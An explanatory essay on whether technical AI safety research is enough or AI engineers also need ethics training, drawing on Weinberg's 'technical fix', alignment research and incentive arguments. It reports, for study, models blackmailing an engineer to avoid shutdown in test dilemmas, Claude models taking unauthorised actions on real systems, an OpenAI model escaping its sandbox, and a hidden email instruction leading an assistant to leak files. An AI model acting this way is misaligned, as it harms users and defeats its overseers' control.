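# Whether Technical Safety Research Is Enough to Make AI Safe, or Engineers Also Need Training in Ethics

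## What does the question mean, and where did it come from?

People who want to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what that requires. Some treat the danger as an engineering problem and think AI systems will be safe if researchers test them well enough and find methods that make them behave as intended. Others think that the people who build AI must also have the right values, and that education or a profession can teach those values. A third group puts more weight on the incentives and organisations around engineers than on technical methods or the engineers' character.

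The dispute matters for what a computer science degree should contain and for whether governments should regulate a product, a company or an occupation. People can easily misunderstand each other when they argue about it, because "safety research", "AI risk" and "ethics training" can each mean several things.

### What technical safety researchers do

Technical safety research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended and how to test whether they do. Much of it now concerns large language models, which are programs that learn to write by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. After this initial training, a model will continue a threatening letter just as it would a recipe, so developers train it further.

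Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, describe the usual safety methods. Developers filter hateful or dangerous material out of the training data and show the model examples of good answers. People or another model then compare its answers, and the developers adjust it towards the kind the judges preferred. This last method works because judging an answer is often easier than writing one, but the advantage shrinks once a model knows more than its judge. Researchers on "scalable oversight" study ways to address this, such as a debate in which a second system argues against the model's answer and a human decides whether the answer withstood the criticism.

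This work is generally called alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals or values its developers intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. This matters because a system can behave well in a test for reasons that will not hold outside it.

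Testing is the other half of the field. In an evaluation, researchers give a model standard tasks to find out what it can do, including things it should not do, such as explaining how to make a dangerous chemical. In red-teaming, testers act as malicious users. Both methods rely on the model's outputs. Interpretability researchers study the computations that produce those outputs, hoping that learning how the model reached its answer will let them predict what it will do next. Casper and Mindermann's agenda also covers tools for monitoring and interrupting a system after release, and ways for society to cope with the failures that still occur.

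Their glossary borrows the distinction between verification and validation from systems engineering. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of "the user, developer, or society". Those three can want different things, so the technical programme already includes the moral question of whose needs count.

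### Which harms count as AI risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a team under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote for governments, divides the risks of AI into three categories. Malicious use covers fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Malfunctions include ordinary accidents, such as flawed code or invented facts, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks come from wide adoption and include people losing their jobs or their habit of thinking for themselves.

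Misuse and accidents call for different remedies. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) separates its subject from AI safety for this reason, using "AI safety" to mean work on harm that nobody intended. A system that does what its user wants can be safe in that narrow sense and still be dangerous if the user is a criminal.

People disagree about how broadly to define AI safety. The 2026 edition of the international report leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all of which the 2025 edition addressed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. The definition affects whether technical research is enough, because better methods might well stop an AI agent from deleting the wrong files but are less helpful when an employer uses an accurate, obedient system to spy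 on its staff.

### Four things people mean by ethics training

Ethics training, broadly defined, is any teaching meant to improve how engineers notice, judge and act on moral questions in their work. Teachers can offer it as a separate course or as short modules within technical courses, an approach called embedded ethics. They differ more fundamentally in what they want the training to achieve.

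One aim of ethics training is for students to know the main moral theories or the rules in a code of conduct. An examiner can check whether they remember them.

Ethics training can also mean training in judgement. Students work through cases and practise spotting what is wrong, who could be harmed and what an engineer could do about it. Someone can be good at this without being able to name an ethical theory, and it is also fairly common for people to know the theories but judge cases badly.

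Ethical formation is the slower process of shaping character and habits over years, until a person raises problems without being told to. Mackenzie (2025), in *Whole-Person Education for AI Engineers*, argues for something of this kind. She worked with fourteen people from different backgrounds who reflected on their own experience, and she concludes that engineers need ethical awareness and social responsibility as well as technical skill. The study shows why its participants want such an education, but it did not test whether one works.

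Finally, members of a profession share commitments, known as professional values, and hold one another to them. A member who ignores these values can lose standing or, where the law provides for it, a licence, so they do not depend on each member's private conscience. *I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025), a study of people who build human-like AI, contrasts them with other engineers, who have professional codes, legally binding standards and licence examinations. For instance, the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States requires members to "perform services only in areas of their competence".

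People can easily ask for one of these and get another. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (2026) includes a warning that developers without ethical literacy may fill in checklists with little care, or find ways to pass an audit without changing anything. As one possible remedy, it suggests a certificate for companies in which a set share of the AI team has taken accredited ethics training. Such a certificate would measure attendance, although the warning was about developers' understanding and perhaps their character.

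### Five claims that can come apart

With the terms separated, the argument turns out to involve at least five claims:

- Technical research is sufficient. With good enough methods AI will be safe, whatever the engineers value.
- Technical research is necessary but not sufficient.
- Engineers' values are necessary. AI will not be safe if the people who build it do not care whether it is.
- Ethics training produces those values.
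- Ethics training is useful but not necessary. It lowers the risk, but other things could do the same job.

Suppose a company plans to release an AI office assistant on Tuesday. On Monday an engineer runs a new test and finds that a hidden instruction in an incoming email can make the assistant forward private files to a stranger.

Technical research matters here because without the test she would not have known about the problem, however good her character. Almost anyone would make a repair that takes an hour, so her values would hardly matter in that case. But if the repair takes three weeks, somebody has to decide whether to accept the delay, and the test result doesn't settle that.

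If the company has a firm rule that a failed test blocks a release, and the person who enforces it gains nothing from an early launch, the release stops even if nobody on the team cares about the strangers whose files are at stake. Without the rule, the outcome depends on whether the engineer speaks up and whether her manager listens. She might speak up because of an ethics course she took, or because of how her parents raised her. She might also have earned top marks in that course and still keep quiet because she is afraid for her job.

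So someone can deny that technical methods are enough without believing that ethics training is what's missing. Casper and Mindermann take roughly this position. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that "developing better methods alone is not enough". They propose stronger incentives and accountability so that developers adopt the methods. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, calls such measures extrinsic because they constrain or pay developers. He contrasts them with intrinsic measures, which make developers want to build safe AI.

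Their point about preventable incidents also shows that "sufficient" is ambiguous. It could mean that the problem is solved once a good method exists, or only once every developer who needs the method uses it properly. The second claim is much easier to believe, but it sets aside whether developers would be motivated to use the method properly, which is a large part of what the two sides disagree about.

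Having good values is likewise different from having ethics training. A company could hire engineers who already care about safety and teach them no ethics. And if good values turned out to be necessary but training didn't produce them, the case for ethics courses would fail even though its main premise, that engineers need good values, was true.

### Where the question came from

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), an early survey, sorts proposals by where each would act. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. Societal proposals include regulating research, giving it up, and fitting AGIs into existing law and markets. Proposals for external constraints would confine a system from outside. Proposals for internal design would make the system itself safe, for example by having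 it learn human values.

The societal proposals included moral improvement, under the heading "Foster positive values". The inventor Ray Kurzweil had argued that no strategy could yet guarantee safe AGI, and that the best course for now was to encourage good values in society, because the machines would then be more likely to reflect them. He hoped to influence a whole culture, of which engineers were only a small part.

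Sotala and Yampolskiy preferred to put design first. They reasoned that some AGIs might never become cooperative however society treated them, so society would need enforcers to restrain them. As the machines gained power, humans could not do this alone and would need help from AGIs that already had the right values. Somebody would therefore have to solve the design problem anyway, and a good design might also work if AI gained power too quickly for society to adapt. This is a strong argument against relying on the socialisation of machines, but a weaker one for the claim that design is enough, and they did not use it to make that claim. They also listed regulation among the promising medium-term measures and insisted that making only some AGIs safe would not avert catastrophe.

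As part of this argument, they wrote that despite a long history of trying, society knows of no method that reliably instils chosen values in human minds. This bears directly on the education of engineers. Their examples were therapy for psychopaths, cult indoctrination and social engineering by dictatorships, all very different from a university seminar, and getting a willing student to report a fault promptly is surely easier than giving a psychopath a conscience. Still, anyone who claims that training produces the right values has to answer them with evidence.

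In 2018, Brundage and colleagues, a group of 26 authors from universities, companies and other organisations, included ethics education in a research agenda that drew on a workshop held in Oxford the year before. One of their four priority areas was "Promoting a culture of responsibility", which covered education in the ethical and socially responsible use of technology, ethical statements and standards, and protection for whistleblowers. They included technical defences elsewhere in the same agenda, so they did not present ethics education as a rival to technical work.

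They raised most of this as questions, asking which ways of teaching scientists and engineers work best, whether philosophers should teach the courses or the AI community should develop its own teachers, and how a course could avoid becoming a formality. They noted that no long-term research yet existed on whether such teaching affected AI researchers' careers and decisions. They also worried that, without some way to make sure companies followed standards, ethical statements could amount to "greenwash".

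Meanwhile the researchers were dividing into two communities, AI safety and AI ethics. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) dates the formal beginnings of both to the mid-2010s. AI safety began with alignment and with fears that a future AGI could threaten human existence. AI ethics grew out of older work on the social effects of algorithms and gained momentum as deployed systems did visible harm. It focused on fairness, privacy and accountability.

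Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate the two fields are. They used keyword lists and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and traced who had written papers with whom. Both researchers belonged to the same field in 83.1% of the links between co-authors. Of the pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were connected through a chain of five or fewer co-author links, compared with the 21.5% expected by chance.

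The gap is real but narrower than their summary suggests. They emphasise that a small elite connects the two fields, since the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the fields. But when they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so nearly all of that concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than the authors' fields. Among pairs of ethics researchers, 15.0% could be connected in five steps, a slightly smaller share than for pairs of one ethics and one safety researcher. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used the vocabulary of both fields.

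The papers' subject matter is more lopsided. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to classify 3,536 papers on AI ethics and AI safety, and checked part of its work by hand. They found that 95.4% did not engage substantively with the other field, and that 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never mentioned it. Some of this is ordinary specialisation, since a paper on defending a model against hostile inputs has no obvious need to discuss fairness. The papers that did engage with both fields often discussed whose values an AI system should follow.

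This division differs from the dispute over ethics training, since an AI ethics researcher who measures bias in a hiring program is doing technical work, and plenty of safety researchers chose their careers for strong moral reasons. The two are connected by how people learn the subject. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a 2025 reply to the first international report, attributes that report's focus on technical solutions partly to the dominance of software engineers and computer scientists, who use the concepts natural to their disciplines. *I Hadn't Thought About That* makes a related point about universities, many of which put "ethical" or "human-centred" AI in one department or programme and "technical" AI in another. Students on the technical side may then get too little training in recognising ethical problems raised by their own work.

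## What is the case for relying on technical safety research?

The case for relying on technical research predates worries about AI. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, argued for it in the 1960s as a way to address war, water shortages and road deaths. Most of his reasons also apply to AI, as do some of the objections to them.

### Weinberg's technical fix

Weinberg (1966), in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, asked whether engineers could get round social problems without first changing the people who cause them. He thought a social problem exists because many individuals behave in ways that society finds unacceptable, so solving it means persuading or forcing many of them to act differently. He called this "social engineering", and its tools included law, moral teaching and education. It is slow because people dislike giving up something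 they want now for a distant common good. His alternative was the technical fix (he wrote "Technological Fix"), a device that removes or shrinks the problem without changing people's attitudes.

In a lecture six weeks earlier, *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), he had explained more fully why devices are easier. Only a few people have to agree to one. President Kennedy's decision to send a man to the moon, made almost alone, was enough to start the programme. Success is also easy to recognise, since a rocket either reaches orbit or blows up on the launching pad, while nobody can say when a city is renewed enough. And a device can work with human nature as it is, "with all its cupidity and crassness and indolence".

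Contraception was one of Weinberg's main examples. A woman who accepts an intrauterine device decides once, instead of having to stay motivated to take a pill every day, so she needs much less persuasion. He also borrowed an example from the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, who held that a safer car would reduce traffic deaths sooner, and probably more surely, than a campaign to teach careful driving. Weinberg reasoned that if people insist on driving drunk, engineers can give them cars in which they survive a crash. This is a good argument where drivers are concerned, but such a car may not protect pedestrians.

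Some of his other examples were much bolder. He thought the hydrogen bomb was the nearest thing to a technical fix for war, because it made leaders fear for their own lives without making them kinder. For water shortages, he proposed desalting seawater with nuclear power instead of asking Californians to water their lawns less. He expected huge desalting plants on many dry coasts within ten to twenty years.

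By the end of the essay, the man who named the technical fix had conceded that it was not sufficient. He thought technical fixes tend to be incomplete and "metastable", meaning stable for now but easy to upset, and that they tend to replace one social problem with another. He granted that technology "will never replace social engineering", but believed a fix could make a hard social problem easier and give people time for the slower work.

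### Objections to the technical fix

The idea circulated decades before Weinberg named it. The historian Sean Johnston, in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (2018), recounts a story that Howard Scott, who led a movement for government by technical experts, told a newspaper in 1921. Laws, policing and public education had not stopped passengers from falling off the crowded platforms of streetcars, so engineers built streetcars without platforms.

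Conditions favoured this fix because the danger had one physical cause, the streetcars' designers could remove it, and passengers gave up little that they valued. Weinberg proposed a very different kind of fix after the Watts riots in Los Angeles in August 1965. Johnston (2018) recounts in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* that harsh police treatment of a Black motorist had set off a week of unrest. Two days after it ended, Weinberg wrote to a White House science adviser suggesting air conditioners for slum housing, because riots seemed to come in the hottest weather. In a second letter he estimated that equipping some 150,000 homes would cost $40 million. He meant the plan to gain time for deeper changes, and he admitted that it might be heartless.

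Critics objected most to this way of describing a problem. The philosopher Arne Naess argued that technical fixes look reasonable largely because somebody has framed the problem narrowly, usually in a way that protects how people already live. The sociologists Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer accepted safer cars and the polio vaccine, which serve widely shared values, but thought Weinberg overlooked the social causes of poverty. Richard Meier, a planner who shared much of Weinberg's optimism, criticised his later scheme for vast nuclear complexes that would supply whole regions with water, fertiliser and power. Meier wrote that earlier industrial complexes had been "dismal failures" because they had not dealt with "people problems" such as laws, education and management. Others worried that technical fixes give unelected experts power.

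Weinberg replied that social fixes also have side effects, and that they go wrong more often than technical ones because they address the root of the problem. Marx's programme was one of his examples. This is a fair answer to the complaint about side effects, though he supported it with examples rather than a count. It doesn't answer Naess's objection, since a fix without side effects can still address the wrong problem.

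The Brookings Institution commentary *Can We Design A Good Technical Fix?* recommends that developers study a fix's unwanted effects and consult the people who will live with it long before they finish the design. Those people could then tell the engineers if they have picked the wrong problem.

Weinberg's experience with nuclear power seems to have changed his own mind somewhat. He lost his post at Oak Ridge in 1973 after publicly criticising reactor safety. According to Johnston, he went on to call for both "inherently safe" reactors and a "nuclear priesthood" of specialists to look after them in guarded clusters far from towns.

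### The argument applied to AI

Put as strongly as possible, Weinberg's reasoning gives this case for technical safety research:

1. A safe design protects people whoever uses it.
2. Developers can test the design before they release it.
3. They can copy it at almost no cost.
4. Character forms slowly, differs from one person to the next, and nobody can check it.
5. So anyone with a fixed budget should spend it on the design and not on the designers.

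The claim that a design works no matter who uses it was nearly true of the streetcar and is partly true of an AI model. A model that won't help with blackmail refuses everyone who asks, kind or cruel, but someone may remove its safeguards or use a safety advance to cause harm. The developer also has to adopt the design, much as a woman has to accept the intrauterine device. This seems to help the technical case, because only a few companies train the most capable models and only they need convincing.

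The same fact also supports the case for ethics training, though. Weinberg despaired of social engineering because it meant changing the habits of millions of drivers and water users. The people who build frontier AI are a far smaller group, and their employers choose them, so the size of the group is not an objection to teaching them ethics.

Testing is harder for AI than it was for Weinberg's rockets, since a model's good behaviour in a test may not last outside it. But a design is still easier to test than a person, which is the comparison that matters for the argument. Researchers can put one model through thousands of temptations, start it afresh each time, and compare it with a copy they trained differently, which no employer can do with an engineer.

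Copying also works better for software than for virtue, but it spreads mistakes too. Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so a fault that the tests miss will be in all of them. Engineers differ from one another, and this variation, which the argument treats as a defect of character, is partly why a second reviewer catches what the first one missed.

People can check character to some extent. Employers ask how someone behaved in previous jobs, and colleagues soon learn who reports bad news and who hides it. These checks are crude compared with a battery of automated tests, but they have some value. It is harder to dispute that character forms slowly, and Sotala and Yampolskiy's observation that society has no reliable way to instil chosen values in people supports this.

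The list leaves out the premise that a safe design exists or soon will. The intrauterine device was already available when Weinberg praised it. But he said in his April lecture that the United States had spent about a billion dollars finding out that a nuclear-powered aircraft was too difficult to be worth pursuing. Whether safe AI is more like the intrauterine device or the aircraft depends on what the research has achieved.

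### Can training make a model behave well in new situations?

Some of the best evidence for the technical case comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In 2025 its researchers reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in invented dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behavior out of Claude.

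They measured success with three scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, the model in most of these experiments, gave in 22% of the time on average. The researchers first generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had resisted, and trained it on those, but this lowered the rate only to 15%.

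They then gave the model extra instructions to think about honesty, rules and human authority while it wrote the good answers, and removed these instructions before training on the results. The model resisted temptation in both sets of transcripts, but it explained its ethical reasons more often in the new set. Training on these answers cut the rate to about 3%. A larger set of about 85 million tokens (words and word fragments) cut it to about 1%.

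The researchers got the same result with far less data by using conversations that looked quite different from the test. In these, a user rather than Claude faces the dilemma, and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. Claude only gives advice, which fits its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of close imitations of the test, and the resulting model also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% when the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better.

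In another experiment, researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on invented stories of AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories did not target blackmail.

So what a model learns in one setting can change what it does in another, and the case for technical research depends on this. It is less certain how far the effect extends. The advice conversations were about breaking rules for a good end, and the tests tempt the model to do much the same, so the tests differed from the training more in form than in moral content. Kutasov and colleagues also tried many datasets and selected the ones that did best on these tests, which tends to make the chosen datasets look better than they are, though the broader assessment partly guards against this. They found that the gains survived later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises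 tasks and earns rewards. But those tasks were about avoiding harm, and practice that rewards something else would be a harder test.

Their results also show that test results can be misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on imitation dilemmas, and it almost stopped blackmailing people in the test. In situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model with broader training. The researchers call this direct training risky because it lowers the misbehavior score without removing much of the underlying fault. Weinberg's rocket engineers didn't face this problem, because a rocket can't be trained to look as if it has reached orbit when it hasn't.

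Anthropic got its best results from an unusual kind of technical fix. It taught a model the reasons for good conduct and described a good character in detail, which is roughly what supporters of ethical formation want for engineers. The company could test different curricula on copies of the same model and measure the results. These results don't show that human students would respond in the same way.

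### How far the research had got by December 2026

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), at the same company, gave a less optimistic account in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found some training that generalizes, while Lindsey described what often happens. But developers who rely on a method need to know in advance when it will work, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why theirs does.

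Lindsey's main subject was interpretability. His team used to aim to fully understand how neural networks work, but over the past year it moved most of its effort to research that should help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Some of the new tools are already useful. Anthropic runs monitors based on methods that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

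This matters for the claim that developers can test a design, because a full account of how a model works would have come closest to the clear verdict that Weinberg expected from engineering. Without one, developers depend more on observing models' behavior and reading their written reasoning. Lindsey is concerned that written reasoning will reveal less as models improve, since the newest ones can solve more problems without it.

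Events outside the laboratory are also a reason for caution about the test scores. In summer 2026, Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to faults in alignment, including a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

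### Why some researchers still expect a technical solution

Optimists in the field mostly claim that the methods are improving and will keep improving. *Teaching Claude Why*, co-written by Jan Leike and Chris Olah, two of the best-known safety researchers, expects that "further scaling of these techniques will continue to work" on future Claude models. It bases this on findings that larger datasets kept helping, that the benefits of different methods added up, and that the models Anthropic released improved. The paper also says that its methods are not sufficient on their own and that aligning superintelligent models "is still an unsolved problem".

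In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, Joe Carlsmith (2025), a philosopher who writes about AI risk, set out to describe how the highest-stakes version of the alignment problem "gets solved at a technical level". He told the audience that other aspects of the problem were "also crucially important", so he was not arguing that technical work is enough.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called most current language models "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose between the values that Claude 3 Opus would reach after long reflection and those that an ordinary person would reach, he thought it would be a close call, but he would probably pick Claude's. If he is right, model training has already given at least one model values that compare well with an average person's. Hubinger was still very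 worried about future systems and, as his title suggests, did not expect today's success to continue by itself.

A newer reason for optimism is that AI systems can do some of the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave each one fault to reduce, such as deception or flattery of the user. Each one searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on a single chip, and tried to improve the model's scores on safety tests without making it less capable. The best methods worked on all ten faults the team studied. They also held up on tests the system had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The best automated methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to work on the same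 tests.

The result is impressive, but the team chose faults that researchers already know how to measure. The hardest parts of alignment have no agreed score for an automated researcher to improve. Anthropic describes the findings as "early positive signals" and notes that nobody checked whether the improvements would last through extensive training on other tasks.

In November 2026, after the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, two writers on the forum LessWrong took the result as a good sign for alignment. Halberstadt (2026), in *Why I support prosaic alignment*, thinks today's training methods only have to work until a later model can solve alignment, though he does not expect them to work on a superintelligent system. He thinks a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis makes this plausible. Snider (2026),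 in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, adds that superhuman research ability arrived before AI could act independently across the wider world. He calls this order lucky and admits that nobody planned it.

This is Weinberg's hope of buying time, except that the machine is now expected to do the research in that time. The weak point is checking its answers. A computer can verify a mathematical proof line by line, but no program can yet verify that a proposal for aligning a superintelligent system would succeed. Chen and colleagues draw a similar distinction to explain why they chose measurable faults. On tasks that people find hard to judge, an automated researcher's errors could go unnoticed.

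### Spending a fixed budget

Cheap automated research would strengthen the case for spending the money on design. Half an hour of computing on one chip costs very little, whereas an ethics seminar still requires a teacher and an afternoon of each participant's time.

But the activity that has achieved more so far is not always the better use of additional money. A company that already runs thousands of safety experiments may learn little from one more. If nobody on its staff knows how to raise a safety concern, an afternoon's instruction could do more good. The instruction could also change nothing, in which case the money would be better spent on experiments. Choosing between them requires evidence about the effects of the teaching as well as the technical research.

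Technical safety research and ethics training seldom compete for the same budget. A foundation may have to choose between funding a safety laboratory and funding a course for engineers, but a university mostly does not face that choice. Adding twenty hours of ethics to a computer science degree takes no computing power away from Anthropic, although it does leave less time for other courses, one of which might be on AI safety.

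Even where the budget argument works, it shows only that the design should get the money first. The research of 2026 has produced methods for several well-defined failures, but not for every serious one. Developers could also respond to safer systems by taking bigger risks, or refuse to pay for the methods at all. Weinberg's example of the safer car has the same weakness, because engineers could design one but manufacturers were not building it voluntarily, which is why Nader was campaigning.

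## Why might technical safety research fall short even when it works?

Even if technical safety research lets developers make an AI system pursue exactly the goals they choose, and check that it does, people still have to choose the goals, pay for the methods and decide who may use the system. Some researchers think bad enough decisions could cancel out the technical success.

### The same method in different hands

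Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself, because its effects depend on who receives it and how they use it. He was writing for colleagues who hoped to find a research area so plainly good that they would never have to think about company ethics or international politics. He thinks no such area exists, even in safety and alignment research.

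Critch's examples are properties that safety researchers usually want. An obedient AI does what its user intends, so a user who is building an unsafe AGI can have it write the code. Critch points out that this used to sound like science fiction and is now standard practice. Interpretability helps developers understand what they are building, which also lets them build it faster and could intensify a race. A truthful AI gives correct answers to everyone, including someone trying to get a dangerous system to work.

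Critch also rejects sorting research into work that makes people safer and work that speeds AI up. Customers want products that follow instructions, so companies adopt better methods for getting AI to follow them almost immediately, both to ship products and to build internal tools. He doesn't conclude that this research is harmful, or even that speeding AI up always is. If a delay let a huge stock of computing hardware build up, a later system might become powerful very abruptly. He advises researchers to work out how people will use an idea before assuming it will help.

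Obedience is Critch's strongest example, because the harm comes from the property the researchers were trying to produce. With interpretability, the harm is a side effect and could be small. One reader suggested a clearer case than any of Critch's, in which a dictator enforces his rule with an AI that reliably accepts human correction.

Another reader objected that the argument depends on what "alignment" means. If an obedient AI helps a reckless user destroy the world, one can say either that alignment failed or that it succeeded but didn't prevent the disaster. Under the second definition, it makes sense to study alignment by itself, and research on obedience can still be expected to help on balance. This is especially plausible to someone who thinks disaster is much more likely to come from badly specified goals than from an AI that obeys the wrong people.

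Research that makes AI easier to control lowers the total risk of catastrophe unless it also raises the risk of misuse enough to cancel the gain. Let *m* be the chance that an AI nobody can control causes a catastrophe, and let *u* be the chance that, if this doesn't happen, people cause one with an AI they can control. The total risk is then *m* + (1 − *m*)*u*. With invented figures of 20% for *m* and 30% for *u*, the total is 44%. If research halves *m* to 10% and *u* stays the same, the total falls to 37%. If the same research also raises *u* to 40%, perhaps because more people can now use powerful AI for their own ends, the total is 46%, which is higher than it was before the research.

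The critic is right that obedience research helps whenever the risk from human use stays the same, even if that risk is large. But Critch argues that this risk may rise. Experiments on a model can't settle whether it will, because that depends on who gets the model and what restrains them. The dispute about definitions matters less, since the total risk is the same whichever part of it people call alignment.

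The value of publicly demonstrating how to strip the safeguards from a model comes largely from the decision to publish. Someone cited such a demonstration as an example of technical work that makes people take safety seriously, and proposed that such work is nearly always good. The reply was that a disreputable company could do the same research, keep the results private and use them to get round the safeguards.

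### Who pays for safety

Developers also have to be willing to make the sacrifices that safety methods require. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk to other safety researchers, Krueger (2023) argued that they often won't be, because the sacrifices are large. His main example was keeping a human in the loop, which means having a person approve what the AI does. An AI might take its next step in milliseconds, while an organisation needs weeks to discuss the AI's results and reach a decision. Waiting for staff to decide therefore holds a company back more as AI gets faster.

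Researchers often call the extra cost of a safe system the "alignment tax". Krueger hates the term because it suggests that a developer can pay the tax and then have an aligned system. Much of the cost is for assurance, which means finding out whether the system is safe, and a developer has to pay for it even if the system was already safe.

Krueger also described safety as a common good. When a company spends money to make human extinction less likely, everyone alive benefits, and the company receives only a tiny share of the benefit. He imagined a system that would earn its developer a billion dollars and had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. In a world of about eight billion people, that is 8,000 expected deaths. But the developer would keep all the money and face only a one-in-a-million chance of dying, comparable to the risk of driving a few hundred miles.

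Krueger added that if such systems exist, "we're probably all going to die very quickly". His own figure doesn't support this, because it would take almost 700,000 independent gambles at those odds to make extinction as likely as not. The main problem is the incentive, which would remain even if the odds were much worse. At one in a thousand, about 700 gambles would make extinction as likely as not, and many people have accepted a personal risk of that size for far less than a billion dollars.

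Partial success can make matters worse for a while, which Krueger calls the "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it doesn't do what its users want. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful and then very profitable, but this may happen well before it is trustworthy. Developers are then under strong pressure to release a system that is still dangerous. The Claude models that took unauthorised actions in summer 2026 fit this description fairly well, since they were useful enough to be given real work but not yet trustworthy. Better research is still how developers would get past this stage, so Krueger's argument is a reason to hold back deployment until the research has caught up, rather than to do less research.

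Companies do sometimes delay AI development for safety. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that this was much shorter than the 60 days he had called for. OpenAI paused training in September after a model escaped from its sandbox, an isolated test environment, and reached the internet.

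These delays suggest that companies will make some sacrifices for safety, which is consistent with Krueger's claim that they lack the incentive to make enough. A company that bears the losses from waiting but shares the benefits with everyone would be expected to wait less time than its chief executive thinks wise, although Amodei may have had other reasons for choosing 14 days.

OpenAI's leaders now make much the same argument about themselves. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they wanted common standards so that cautious companies would not lose out to faster ones. They also warned that even "perfectly aligned AI" might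 be beyond human control if it far exceeded human understanding. Faisal notes that they did not say who would set the limits or how anyone would enforce them. Formal models of AI races examine when rivals would keep to such limits.

### Choosing what a model should value

Even if an alignment technique worked perfectly, and its developer had plenty of money and no rivals, the developer would still have to decide whom the AI should serve. Krueger thinks an AI aligned with each of its users could lead to something like anarchy, as if everybody woke up tomorrow a thousand times smarter and started exploiting flaws in the law that they are now too slow to notice. People might adapt if the change came smoothly enough. An AI aligned only with its developer would instead concentrate power, as if Altman alone woke up a million times smarter.

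Companies usually aim for a model that helps its users within limits the company sets, so they have to decide where those limits go. Suppose a hospital gives its patients an AI assistant. A patient asks it for her chances of survival, but her family has asked it not to tell her. Researchers could train the assistant to answer or to deflect the question, and measure how reliably it does either. They could also survey patients about their preferences. But none of this would show whether her wish to know should outweigh her family's wish to protect her.

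*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by the engineer Roel Dobbe with Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Yonatan Mintz, argues that people use words like "safe" vaguely and that mathematical formalism alone can't remove the vagueness. In its view, the people a system affects have to deliberate about that vagueness, so developers need to give them ways to object. *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), by the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, argues that no group of experts, and certainly not technologists alone, should decide which harms matter and which values an AI should follow.

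Developers can also make such a choice without noticing it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that American healthcare providers used to decide which patients should get extra care. Its developers measured how ill each patient was by the cost of their past care. Less money is spent on Black patients than on others with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated how much care they needed. The developers had worried about bias but still missed this, and predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed the problem.

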